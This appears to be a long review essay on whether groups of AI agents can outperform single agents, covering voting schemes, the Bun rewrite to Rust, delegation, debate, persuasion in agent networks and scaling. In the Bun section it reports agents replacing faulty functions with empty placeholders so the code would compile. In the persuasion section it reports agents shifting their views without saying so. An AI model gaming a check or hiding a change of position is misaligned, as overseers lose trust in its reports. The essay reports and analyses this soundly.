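| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. Weaker agents need far more votes. If p is 0.6, a 90% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step. If p is below one half, voting makes errors more likely, as it does for Condorcet's juries.

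The size of the steps matters too. If each agent wrote 1,000 steps at once and the system voted on whole blocks, two agents would almost never produce the same correct block, so nearly all the work would be wasted. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would cost over ten thousand times as much as voting on single steps, for the same accuracy per step and the same 90% chance of success.

### What the million-step puzzle tested

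Meyerson and colleagues tried MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could usually handle five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, with a required lead of three, and got every move right.

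The formula assumes that attempts at a step fail independently, but some steps were unusually hard for the model. When the system accepted rambling answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than they would have been if errors were independent. MAKER instead discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that both are signs of confused reasoning. This removed some of the shared errors.

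One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues printed two of the wrong answers, and both contained the same illegal move, based on a misreading of which disk was on top. The two answers gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them separately. It was partly luck that the votes for this mistake were split.

The puzzle was a very easy test of splitting and combining, because people had supplied the whole decomposition in advance. Every request included the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Each step therefore had exactly one right answer, and the next agent could learn all it needed to know about the past from the position of the disks.

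Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They also describe a preliminary system that plans its own work. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each half. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy, better than a single agent. But schoolchildren learn to split up long multiplication, and the method presumably appears often in the model's training data.

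They also suggest that today's models have nearly all the raw intelligence needed to build superintelligence out of them. The puzzle can't support that claim, because no agent had to work out how to solve anything. It is also unclear whether the result needed many agents, since MAKER used the same model throughout and one could equally describe it as a single agent that clears its memory after each move and checks its work. The experiment does show that small random errors need not stop a very long task if someone can define the steps and the model usually gets them right.

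### Porting Bun

A large software project in 2026 was divided less neatly. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its developers had written most of it in the language Zig. Memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many such errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the Claude model he used, so this is a company's account of its own product.

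Sumner himself made the main decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to stay as close as possible to the original code. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on the remaining 1,445. At the peak, 64 agents worked in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or fixed code, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

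According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the resulting code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into making the pieces compile, fit together and pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed them all and Sumner merged it.

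Most of the trouble came from connections between the parts. Within minutes of the full run starting, agents sharing a folder issued commands that shelved or wiped each other's unfinished work. Sumner had also wanted to divide the new program into about 100 packages, but many of them depended on each other in circles. He needed one round of agents to decide where the code that caused this belonged and another to move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which were easy to divide among agents because each came with its location.

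Vague instructions also caused problems. When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. He read the output for much of the eleven days, and when he found a fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, not counting Sumner's own time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but nobody tested that estimate. He lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 known cases in which it broke something that used to work, all since fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that the new version was in use by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

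Bun is much better evidence than the Hanoi puzzle that a collective can do valuable work. Its agents had to handle dependencies that nobody had mapped in advance. But people had already spent years writing the old program, which served as a complete specification, and an extensive set of tests. Most of the work was divided by original file. A team asked to design a new program of the same size would not have those files or tests.

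### What delegation requires

Besides splitting the work, Sumner had to tell the agents which actions they could take and what would count as finished, and notice when they misunderstood him. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agent systems neglect these parts of delegation, which they take to include transferring authority and responsibility as well as work. Under their proposed framework, which they have not tested, the delegator should settle each agent's role, resources and reporting duties, and how to verify the result, before the work begins.

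Part of the framework from Tomašev and colleagues would have helped with Bun. They recommend that an agent delegating work grant only the permissions needed for that work. Sumner at first relied on written instructions to keep the agents from interfering with each other. When he ran Bun's heavier tests, which could use up a machine's memory or start thousands of processes, he found that the agents needed stronger isolation and had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still crashed several times.

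Delegation gets harder when agents delegate in turn. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should send A a signed report on C's work, and that A should check how well B monitors others. They also worry that each agent in a chain will carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top passes down the whole chain. If an orchestrator has ten subordinates, each of whom has ten more, and so on, there are a million agents at the sixth level. If each handover distorts the purpose of the task 5% of the time, about a quarter of them will be working on something slightly wrong (1 − 0.95⁶). A flatter organisation has fewer handovers, but each orchestrator has more agents to supervise and may become a bottleneck.

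All this supervision adds overhead, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that an agent will often use fewer resources by doing short, simple tasks itself. Delegating single moves was practical in MAKER because the system used the same template for every handover and settled each step by counting matching answers.

Tomašev and colleagues' most demanding rule is that a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result is too subjective or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each part can be checked with something like a formal proof or an automated test. It is unclear whether this can work for open-ended research, which they list among the kinds of work that are hard to verify. For example, an orchestrator deciding whether a line of research deserves ten more years of funding can ask separately about its likely cost, its chance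 of success and the value of its results. But the answers to the last two questions are about as hard to verify as the answer to the original, and splitting them again may not help. Someone also has to judge whether the answers together justify the funding.

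## Discussion within a group and the mix of its members

When nobody can check an answer or split a question any further, people usually talk it over. Discussion could improve on a vote because one member may know something the others don't or have an argument that changes their minds. This works only if the members differ in some useful way and good arguments persuade them more often than bad ones. A group of AI agents may meet neither condition, because its members are often copies of one model, and another agent that sounds confident can talk a language model out of a correct answer.

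### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They had 699 people, in groups of two to five, solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make joint moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation, about as much as general intelligence usually does among individuals. It also predicted how well the groups played draughts against a computer.

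The average intelligence of a group's members and the intelligence of its smartest member were each only weakly related to this factor. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when nobody dominated the conversation.

In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data and argued that the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also suggested that a few groups making little effort on any task could create the appearance of a general ability. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns evenly.

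Woolley and two co-authors disputed Credé and Howardson's analysis in a reply. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others published a larger analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement with Bates and Gupta, because a group that takes an intelligence test together mainly needs someone who can solve the problems, while a group that negotiates needs more than that.

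Whoever is right, the factor only compares groups with other groups, so a group could rank first and still do worse than its best member would alone.

No published study appears to have extracted such a factor from groups of language models, although *Superminds Test* (2026) uses Woolley's approach of structured tasks to judge a whole society of agents. Researchers have found a general factor among single models. It explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). These shares are probably so high because the models differ so much in size and training that some are better at everything. Groups built from such models would presumably show a strong general factor too, for the reason Bates and Gupta gave. A fair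 test would compare groups of equally able members that differ only in how they work together, and check whether the same groups still did best on every task.

### Diversity and ability

In a 2004 paper on groups of diverse problem solvers, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known theorem that seems to show the mix of members matters more than their ability. People often sum it up as "diversity trumps ability".

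In their model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is the best. An agent starts from some solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. An agent's ability is the average value of the solutions it ends up with, taken over all starting points. A group works in relay, with each agent starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution any further. Hong and Page assume that:

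1. No agent ever makes a solution worse.
2. No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. Wherever the group is, short of the best solution, at least one kind of agent can improve on it.
4. One kind of agent has higher average ability than every other kind.

According to the theorem, if someone draws a very large pool of agents at random from all the available kinds, a large enough group picked at random from that pool will outperform an equally large group of the pool's individually best agents.

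A small example shows why. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. Agents of kind A can get from 10 or 20 to 40, but can't improve on 30. Agents of kind B can only get from 30 to 40. If all starting points are equally likely, A scores 37.5 on average and B scores 27.5. In a large pool, the best agents are all of kind A, and a thousand of them will still get stuck at 30. A random group will almost certainly contain both kinds, and a group with both always reaches 40.

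The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that it needed an extra assumption to be true, and argued that the repaired version was trivial. The "best" group consists of copies of one agent that is bound to get stuck, while the random group is large enough to include every kind of agent, so whenever it gets stuck, some member can get it moving again. Hong and Page had also run simulations with small groups, where this explanation doesn't apply, but Thompson attributed those results to randomness, not diversity. She thought the mathematics didn't support the claims people had drawn from it about universities and companies.

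The philosopher Daniel Singer defended Page in 2019, arguing that the variety of methods within the random groups does explain their success in the simulations, regardless of how the groups were formed. But the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on how random the problem is. Hong and Page had given every solution a random value, so an agent that did well on one problem had no particular advantage on the next. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, as they do in many real problems, groups of high performers could outperform random groups.

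Thompson's complaint about copies is weaker for AI than for people, because a company may well run a thousand copies of its best model, while no university fills a department with a thousand identical professors. If that model has a blind spot, the example applies, and adding one weaker agent with a different method would help more than adding another thousand copies. The problem is the first assumption, that the group always recognises a better solution. Without a mechanical check, an agent of kind B has to persuade a thousand confident copies that 40 is better than 30.

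### Multi-agent debate

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed a simple way for language models to persuade one another. Several agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and keeps or revises its own answer. After a few rounds, the group takes a majority vote. With this method, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

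Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. Comparing them with one agent that answers once doesn't show whether any improvement came from the debate or just from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison is with a vote over nine separate answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from the debate itself. Its model works roughly like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then hears from two other agents with identical urns, who on average give 1.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones between them. If the agent adds a ball for every answer it hears, it will have on average 7.2 balls out of 12 for the right answer, which is still 60%. A particular debate may shift the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts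 cancel out on average. The agents also come to resemble each other, so the answers pooled in their final vote are less independent.

The agents in this model count opinions and ignore arguments. Debate should help if a correct argument is more convincing than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival analysis in which Hu and colleagues prove that debate can help under certain conditions. Which model fits better depends on how language models respond to each other's reasons.

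In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a fair comparison of debate and voting on 23 small models that anyone can download. For each task, every model answered the same 100 questions in three ways: alone, in a three-round debate among three copies of itself, and by a vote among nine separate answers.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
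| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of the four tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote, and on common-sense questions it did worse. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as much text, because the agents kept rereading each other's answers. Debate at first looked about two points worse than voting overall because long transcripts exceeded the amount of text the models could take in. The deficit disappeared once the researchers fixed this.

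The debates did correct mistakes. More agents switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which suggests that they were not just changing their answers at random. The improvement came almost entirely in the first exchange, and further rounds added nothing. A vote among fresh attempts removed about as many errors as the debates did and cost less money.

Other comparisons slightly favor debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents debated for five rounds about product attributes that shop listings leave unstated. They got 87.9% right, against 86.7% for a vote among ten answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. These differences are all too small to support a forecast about superintelligence, although the models are old or small by current standards,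 and the questions are short ones that a single model can attempt alone.

Ferreira and colleagues expected diversity to make debate work, and tried several ways of adding it. Making some agents' word choices more random than others' had no effect. Giving each agent an unusual character to play, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, made the answers worse. Teams with three nearly identical characters lost the most, between four and seven points on the harder tasks, and teams with very different characters lost less. So playing a character seems to have caused the losses, and variety among the characters seems to have reduced them.

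The third method was to mix different models. In 80 teams of three models each, debate scored 88.4% on average, and a vote among nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. Teams with more capable members did better, but teams with more varied members did not. However, mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, while teams of copies of one model overturned 43%.

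All the agents in these experiments had the same question and no private information, but people often hold meetings because one has talked to the customer and another has seen the accounts. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier work found the clearest benefits of debate where one side knew something the other did not. Agents that have read different documents or run different experiments would do better to share what they know than to vote, because a vote would discard most of it.

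Discussion might also be more useful for producing ideas than for choosing answers. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 from human teams, on six tasks. The models' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity, because they were more novel and about as useful. But the advantage could come from the models themselves and not from their conversation. Testing this would require comparing the teams with the same models working alone.

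### How one agent can sway a group

Agents that listen to each other can also spread a mistake. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) describes experiments in which capable colleagues, or users who seemed to be experts, got an agent to abandon correct reasoning. Voting limits the damage because a mistaken agent has only one vote, whereas in a discussion an agent that never changes its mind can gradually persuade all the others.

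Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with a model that sociologists developed for human opinions. In every round, each agent updates its opinion as follows:

new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × average opinion of the agents it hears]

γ measures how strongly an agent holds to its first opinion, and α how slowly it moves away from its current one. If γ is zero for everyone and one agent never changes its opinion, every agent connected to it will eventually adopt that opinion, whether or not the stubborn agent is competent or has a good reputation. If the others keep some attachment to their first opinions, the result is a compromise in which the stubborn agent may have far more than its fair share of the influence.

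How much more depends on who talks to whom. Suppose the other agents have a γ of 0.1 and an α of 0.5, and listen equally to everyone they can hear. The formulas that Abedini and colleagues derive then give the stubborn agent the following shares of the group's final average opinion:

| Position of the stubborn agent | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, with all messages passing through it | 84% | 82% |
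| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 40% | 0.5% |
| At the edge, heard only by an honest centre | 27% | 0.3% |

Adding members protects a group from a stubborn agent at its edge but hardly at all from one at its centre. In an orchestrated team, the orchestrator is at the centre. The calculation also applies to an honest orchestrator that settles on a bad plan early and doesn't listen to its subordinates, so a larger team would be hardly any safer from its mistakes.

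Even where everyone hears everyone, size helps only if attention is spread evenly. If a wordy or persuasive agent keeps 10% of everybody's attention however large the group becomes, its share levels off at about 31%. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches how groups of language models behave in their experiments. They found that making agents more stubborn protects a group but makes agreement harder. They therefore propose that agents learn during a discussion whom to trust less, which worked well in their tests.

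*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examined 4,400 simulated discussions of policy statements in larger networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent tried to persuade the others. After ten rounds, 69% to 83% of them had moved noticeably towards its position in the four sparser networks, compared with only 22% to 52% in the densest network. Agents not instructed to persuade anyone also passed the message on, and few mentioned that their own view had shifted, so a person who only read the transcripts would have missed much of the change.

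When only one agent argued for a side, the group followed that agent. When two agents argued for opposite sides, the group ended up much closer to the opinion the underlying model gives without any discussion. This is discouraging for groups of copies. But policy statements have no agreed right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a true claim would have had an advantage over a false one.

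### Large conversations among people

Four to seven people can have a real discussion, but in a group of a dozen, most spend nearly all their time waiting to speak. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Louis Rosenberg (2025) describes a way around this limit that he calls conversational swarm intelligence. He runs Unanimous AI, the company that sells it.

The software divides a large group into small ones that talk at the same time, and adds a language model to each. The model picks out the main points of its group's conversation and passes them to the models in other groups, which raise them as another participant would. An idea can so spread through hundreds of people even though each person talks to only a handful. Rosenberg argues that this also limits the influence of loud personalities, because they can dominate only their own small group.

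In one test, about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. Individual estimates were off by 55% on average, the pooled survey estimate by 25%, and the estimate from the connected conversations by 12%. In another test, Unanimous AI and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had groups of 35 people take an intelligence test together. The groups scored 128 on average, while the median member scored 100 and pooling the members' separate answers gave 115. Groups of 25 sports fans who picked fantasy baseball teams for ten weeks did better than 73% of their members did individually.

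Discussion does seem to have beaten plain pooling in the first two tests, which most debates between language models have not done. But Rosenberg himself writes that a collective should aim to beat all its members, not just the median one. If intelligence scores are spread as in the general population, the best of 35 people will score about 132 on average, slightly more than the groups did. The groups did have one advantage, which is that they didn't need to know in advance who their best member was. A jar of gumballs is also a very small test, and people connected with the company carried out most of this research, so independent replication would be more useful than further results of the same kind.

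The design may also bring back a risk it is meant to remove. If the same language model selects which points to pass on in every group, it has some of the power of an agent at the centre of a network.

### Discussion inside one model

A discussion may not need separate participants. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models do better partly because the chain of thought resembles a conversation between people who disagree.

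They collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models. Another language model then checked each chain for four kinds of behaviour: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's text was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective.

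The judging model also estimated the number of distinct voices in each text, along with their personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. To test these judgements, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of real human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. It can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but it could also find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

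The researchers then found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in dialogue. When they strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the pattern instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the pattern strengthened, the model showed more of all four conversational behaviours, and it also checked its results and abandoned dead ends more often.

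This is an impressive gain for such a small intervention, but it is only limited evidence that conversation itself helps. In Countdown, it helps to notice that an attempt has failed and try another, and an expression of surprise may simply prompt the model to do that. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy improved by only about four percentage points more than when they strengthened random patterns unrelated to conversation. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from the particular pattern they selected.

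Another experiment started with a small model and rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers to Countdown puzzles. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, although neither was rewarded. Models that had first studied solutions written as dialogues learnt faster than models that had studied solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 rounds, the dialogue models had reached 38% accuracy and the monologue models 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. However, the model that had studied no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

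These results suggest that questioning and disagreement help a model to reason. They provide little evidence for using many agents, because one model produced all the voices in a single text. If anything, a model that can argue with itself has less need for other agents, which may be one reason why debate between copies of a model improves so little on having them vote.

### The next intelligence explosion

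Two of the researchers behind that study drew a much larger conclusion from it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will be a single enormous mind. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy built that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could.

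Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent facing a hard problem could create copies of itself, give them different parts and combine the results, and each copy could do the same. They recommend that developers draw on a century of research on teams and deliberately build hierarchy, specialisation and organised disagreement into their systems. They also think that billions of agents will need equivalents of courts and markets, with fixed roles that any suitable agent can fill, because training each model to behave well will not be enough. People would remain part of these institutions, and AI systems working for different branches of government would check one another and the AI systems of private companies.

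The history is a good reason to take organisation seriously. But language and writing also gave people more time, more records and larger populations to draw on, so their success doesn't show what interaction contributes by itself. The essay's claim that conversation inside reasoning models "causally accounts" for their advantage on hard problems is stronger than the experiments support, since they changed the conversation only in small models and mostly on one arithmetic puzzle. Its claim that the intelligence explosion is in a sense already here uses the low bar for superintelligence, which human institutions cleared long ago.

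The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can become more stupid than their members as well as smarter. He suggests that the two effects might roughly balance at present, in which case agents trained on human knowledge would reach the same limit as humanity. He cites the diminishing returns on investment in academic science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing as groups get larger. This is suggestive at best, since returns could also fall because the remaining problems are harder.

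Holme admits that nobody knows which story is true, and that his own argument relies on the same analogy with human society that he criticises. AI developers may soon optimise their agents to be quite unlike people, which would make the analogy useless to both sides. He also distrusts predictions of an imminent breakthrough from people with a stake in it, and wants researchers to find out which forces dominate before anyone builds further on either story.

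## What more agents gain and what coordination costs

Holme wanted researchers to find out which forces dominate as groups grow, and several teams have started to measure them. Adding agents could help a group finish a job sooner or solve a problem that a smaller group never would. The case for collective superintelligence depends mostly on solving harder problems, but speed is easier to analyse.

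### Work that has to wait its turn

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors are of limited use when part of a job has to happen in sequence. Suppose one agent would take a day over a job, and a fraction f of the work divides perfectly among N agents. The team then takes (1 − f) + f/N days, so it is faster than the single agent by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 95% of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents finish 6.9 times faster than one, a hundred finish 16.8 times faster and a thousand finish 19.6 times faster. Adding agents can never make the work more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% takes the same time however many there are.

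Under DeepMind's definition of ASI, a system should finish at least ten times faster than tens of thousands of experts, who already work in parallel. On a job where 95% of the work can be divided, a million agents working at human speed would finish only about 0.2% sooner than 10,000 people. Nearly all of the required speedup would have to come from each agent thinking faster.

Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed. Someone with a thousand agents might choose a bigger job, such as reading every paper in a field instead of only the ten most promising, and the sequential part of that job could be a much smaller share. So the law limits how fast a collective can finish a given job, but not how large a job it can take on. It also leaves out coordination, though splitting up a job and combining the results always takes some work.

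### Channels and levels

A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 possible channels between them, a hundred have 4,950 and a thousand have 499,500. If every agent has to keep up with every other, the number of conversations grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

A hierarchy removes most of these channels. Suppose one agent directs ten others, each of those directs ten more, and each of those directs another ten. These 1,111 agents would need 616,605 channels to all talk to each other, but only 1,110 to talk to their direct superiors. However, the hierarchy can lose information. If every manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the workers at the bottom write a thousand reports and the agent at the top reads only ten. Two workers in distant branches might each find half of an answer, and nobody would notice if the summaries left out either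 half.

Human teams lose effort as well as information. In experiments published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard than they did alone, and that this loss per person grew with the size of the group. A larger group still pulled harder in total. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues had people pull alone while believing that others were helping. They still pulled less hard, so poor timing between team members can't explain the whole loss.

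Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

AI agents will probably avoid some of these losses. An agent has no obvious reason to slack off when others are working, and a new copy can start with the same notes as the rest. But it still has to coordinate its work with theirs. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) mentions that researchers have begun to use the Ringelmann effect to estimate the effective size of a team of agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests borrowing from research on how firms grow, and judging each extra agent by what it adds compared with what it costs.

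### The search for a scaling law

As language models get larger, their prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, which lets developers forecast the results of a larger investment. A similar curve for the number of agents would be very useful for forecasting collective superintelligence.

Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, made an early attempt to increase the number of agents, using GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They arranged agents in networks of one to 64 positions. An agent at each position produced a draft, and a critic on each link told the next agent how to improve it. When every position was linked to every other, the largest network had more than a thousand agents, most of them critics. Agents passed on only the improved draft, not the conversation that produced it. Qian and colleagues calculate that, as a result,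 the amount of text the last agent has to read grows in proportion to the number of positions rather than to its square.

Average quality followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of positions, and the Greek letters are constants that differ between network shapes. Quality rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at γ + δ. Most networks levelled off at around a hundred agents, and Qian and colleagues recommend about 16 positions. Taken literally, this law predicts that going from a thousand agents to a million would barely improve quality on the tasks they tested.

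Longer drafts may explain part of the rise before the plateau. Going from one position to 16 made the drafts 7.5 times longer, and longer drafts score higher on some of the scoring methods. On a test of short programs, a single agent that reasoned step by step also did better than the networks, passing 61% of the time compared with 55% for the best of six small networks.

Other tasks get harder as the network grows. *AgentsNet* (2025) gave networks of agents problems that are almost entirely about coordination, such as agreeing on a leader. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily as the networks grew from 20 agents to 100, where it was close to zero. The results probably differ from Qian's partly because a weak agent in one of Qian's networks could still pass on a decent draft, whereas a single agent that names the wrong leader prevents agreement.

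*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, team structure and task with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In orchestrated teams, agents reported to one agent, and in decentralised teams, they could all talk to each other. Hybrid teams were orchestrated but allowed some direct conversation between agents. All five setups had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers tried to give them equal computing budgets.

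| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. Decentralised teams did best on office tasks (+6%) and web research (+9%). Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and structures.

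The finance tasks were easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on operations. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, may take only three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although any one agent could have checked both at once. The agents then used up their budget telling each other what they had found.

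The independent agents' losses are weak evidence about voting, because nobody compared or voted on their answers. Kim and colleagues also report that these agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but that figure comes from an analysis of the agents' working records. Their failure rate on the tasks was much closer to a single agent's, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often.

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their best-supported finding, but the statistical term that measures it was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six kinds of task. A low single-agent success rate also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. A single agent solved about a third of the finance, web and command-line tasks, but an orchestrator clearly improved results only in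 finance.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) a team takes. The number of turns rises with the 1.724th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. This conclusion seems too strong. The curve mixes the effects of team size and team structure, since three independent agents took 11 turns on average and three decentralised ones took 26. When the researchers varied only the size, from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, although the gains for a more capable Google model faded earlier.

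The full formula has 20 terms and explains 37% of the variation in performance on combinations held back for testing. A version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full formula is still useful for choosing a team structure, because it picks the best one 87% of the time on familiar kinds of task, but it doesn't predict what a million agents could do.

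A more recent experiment found a similar limit with only a few agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared a single agent with teams of up to seven on command-line tasks. Costs rose roughly in proportion to team size, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate size, and teams helped only if the underlying model was good enough. Of the tasks a system solved at least once, it solved fewer than half consistently across runs.

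### Giving one agent the same budget

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation. A rough measure of computation is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, that the language models read and write. Anthropic's research tool, which sends several agents to look for information, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. A fair comparison lets the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

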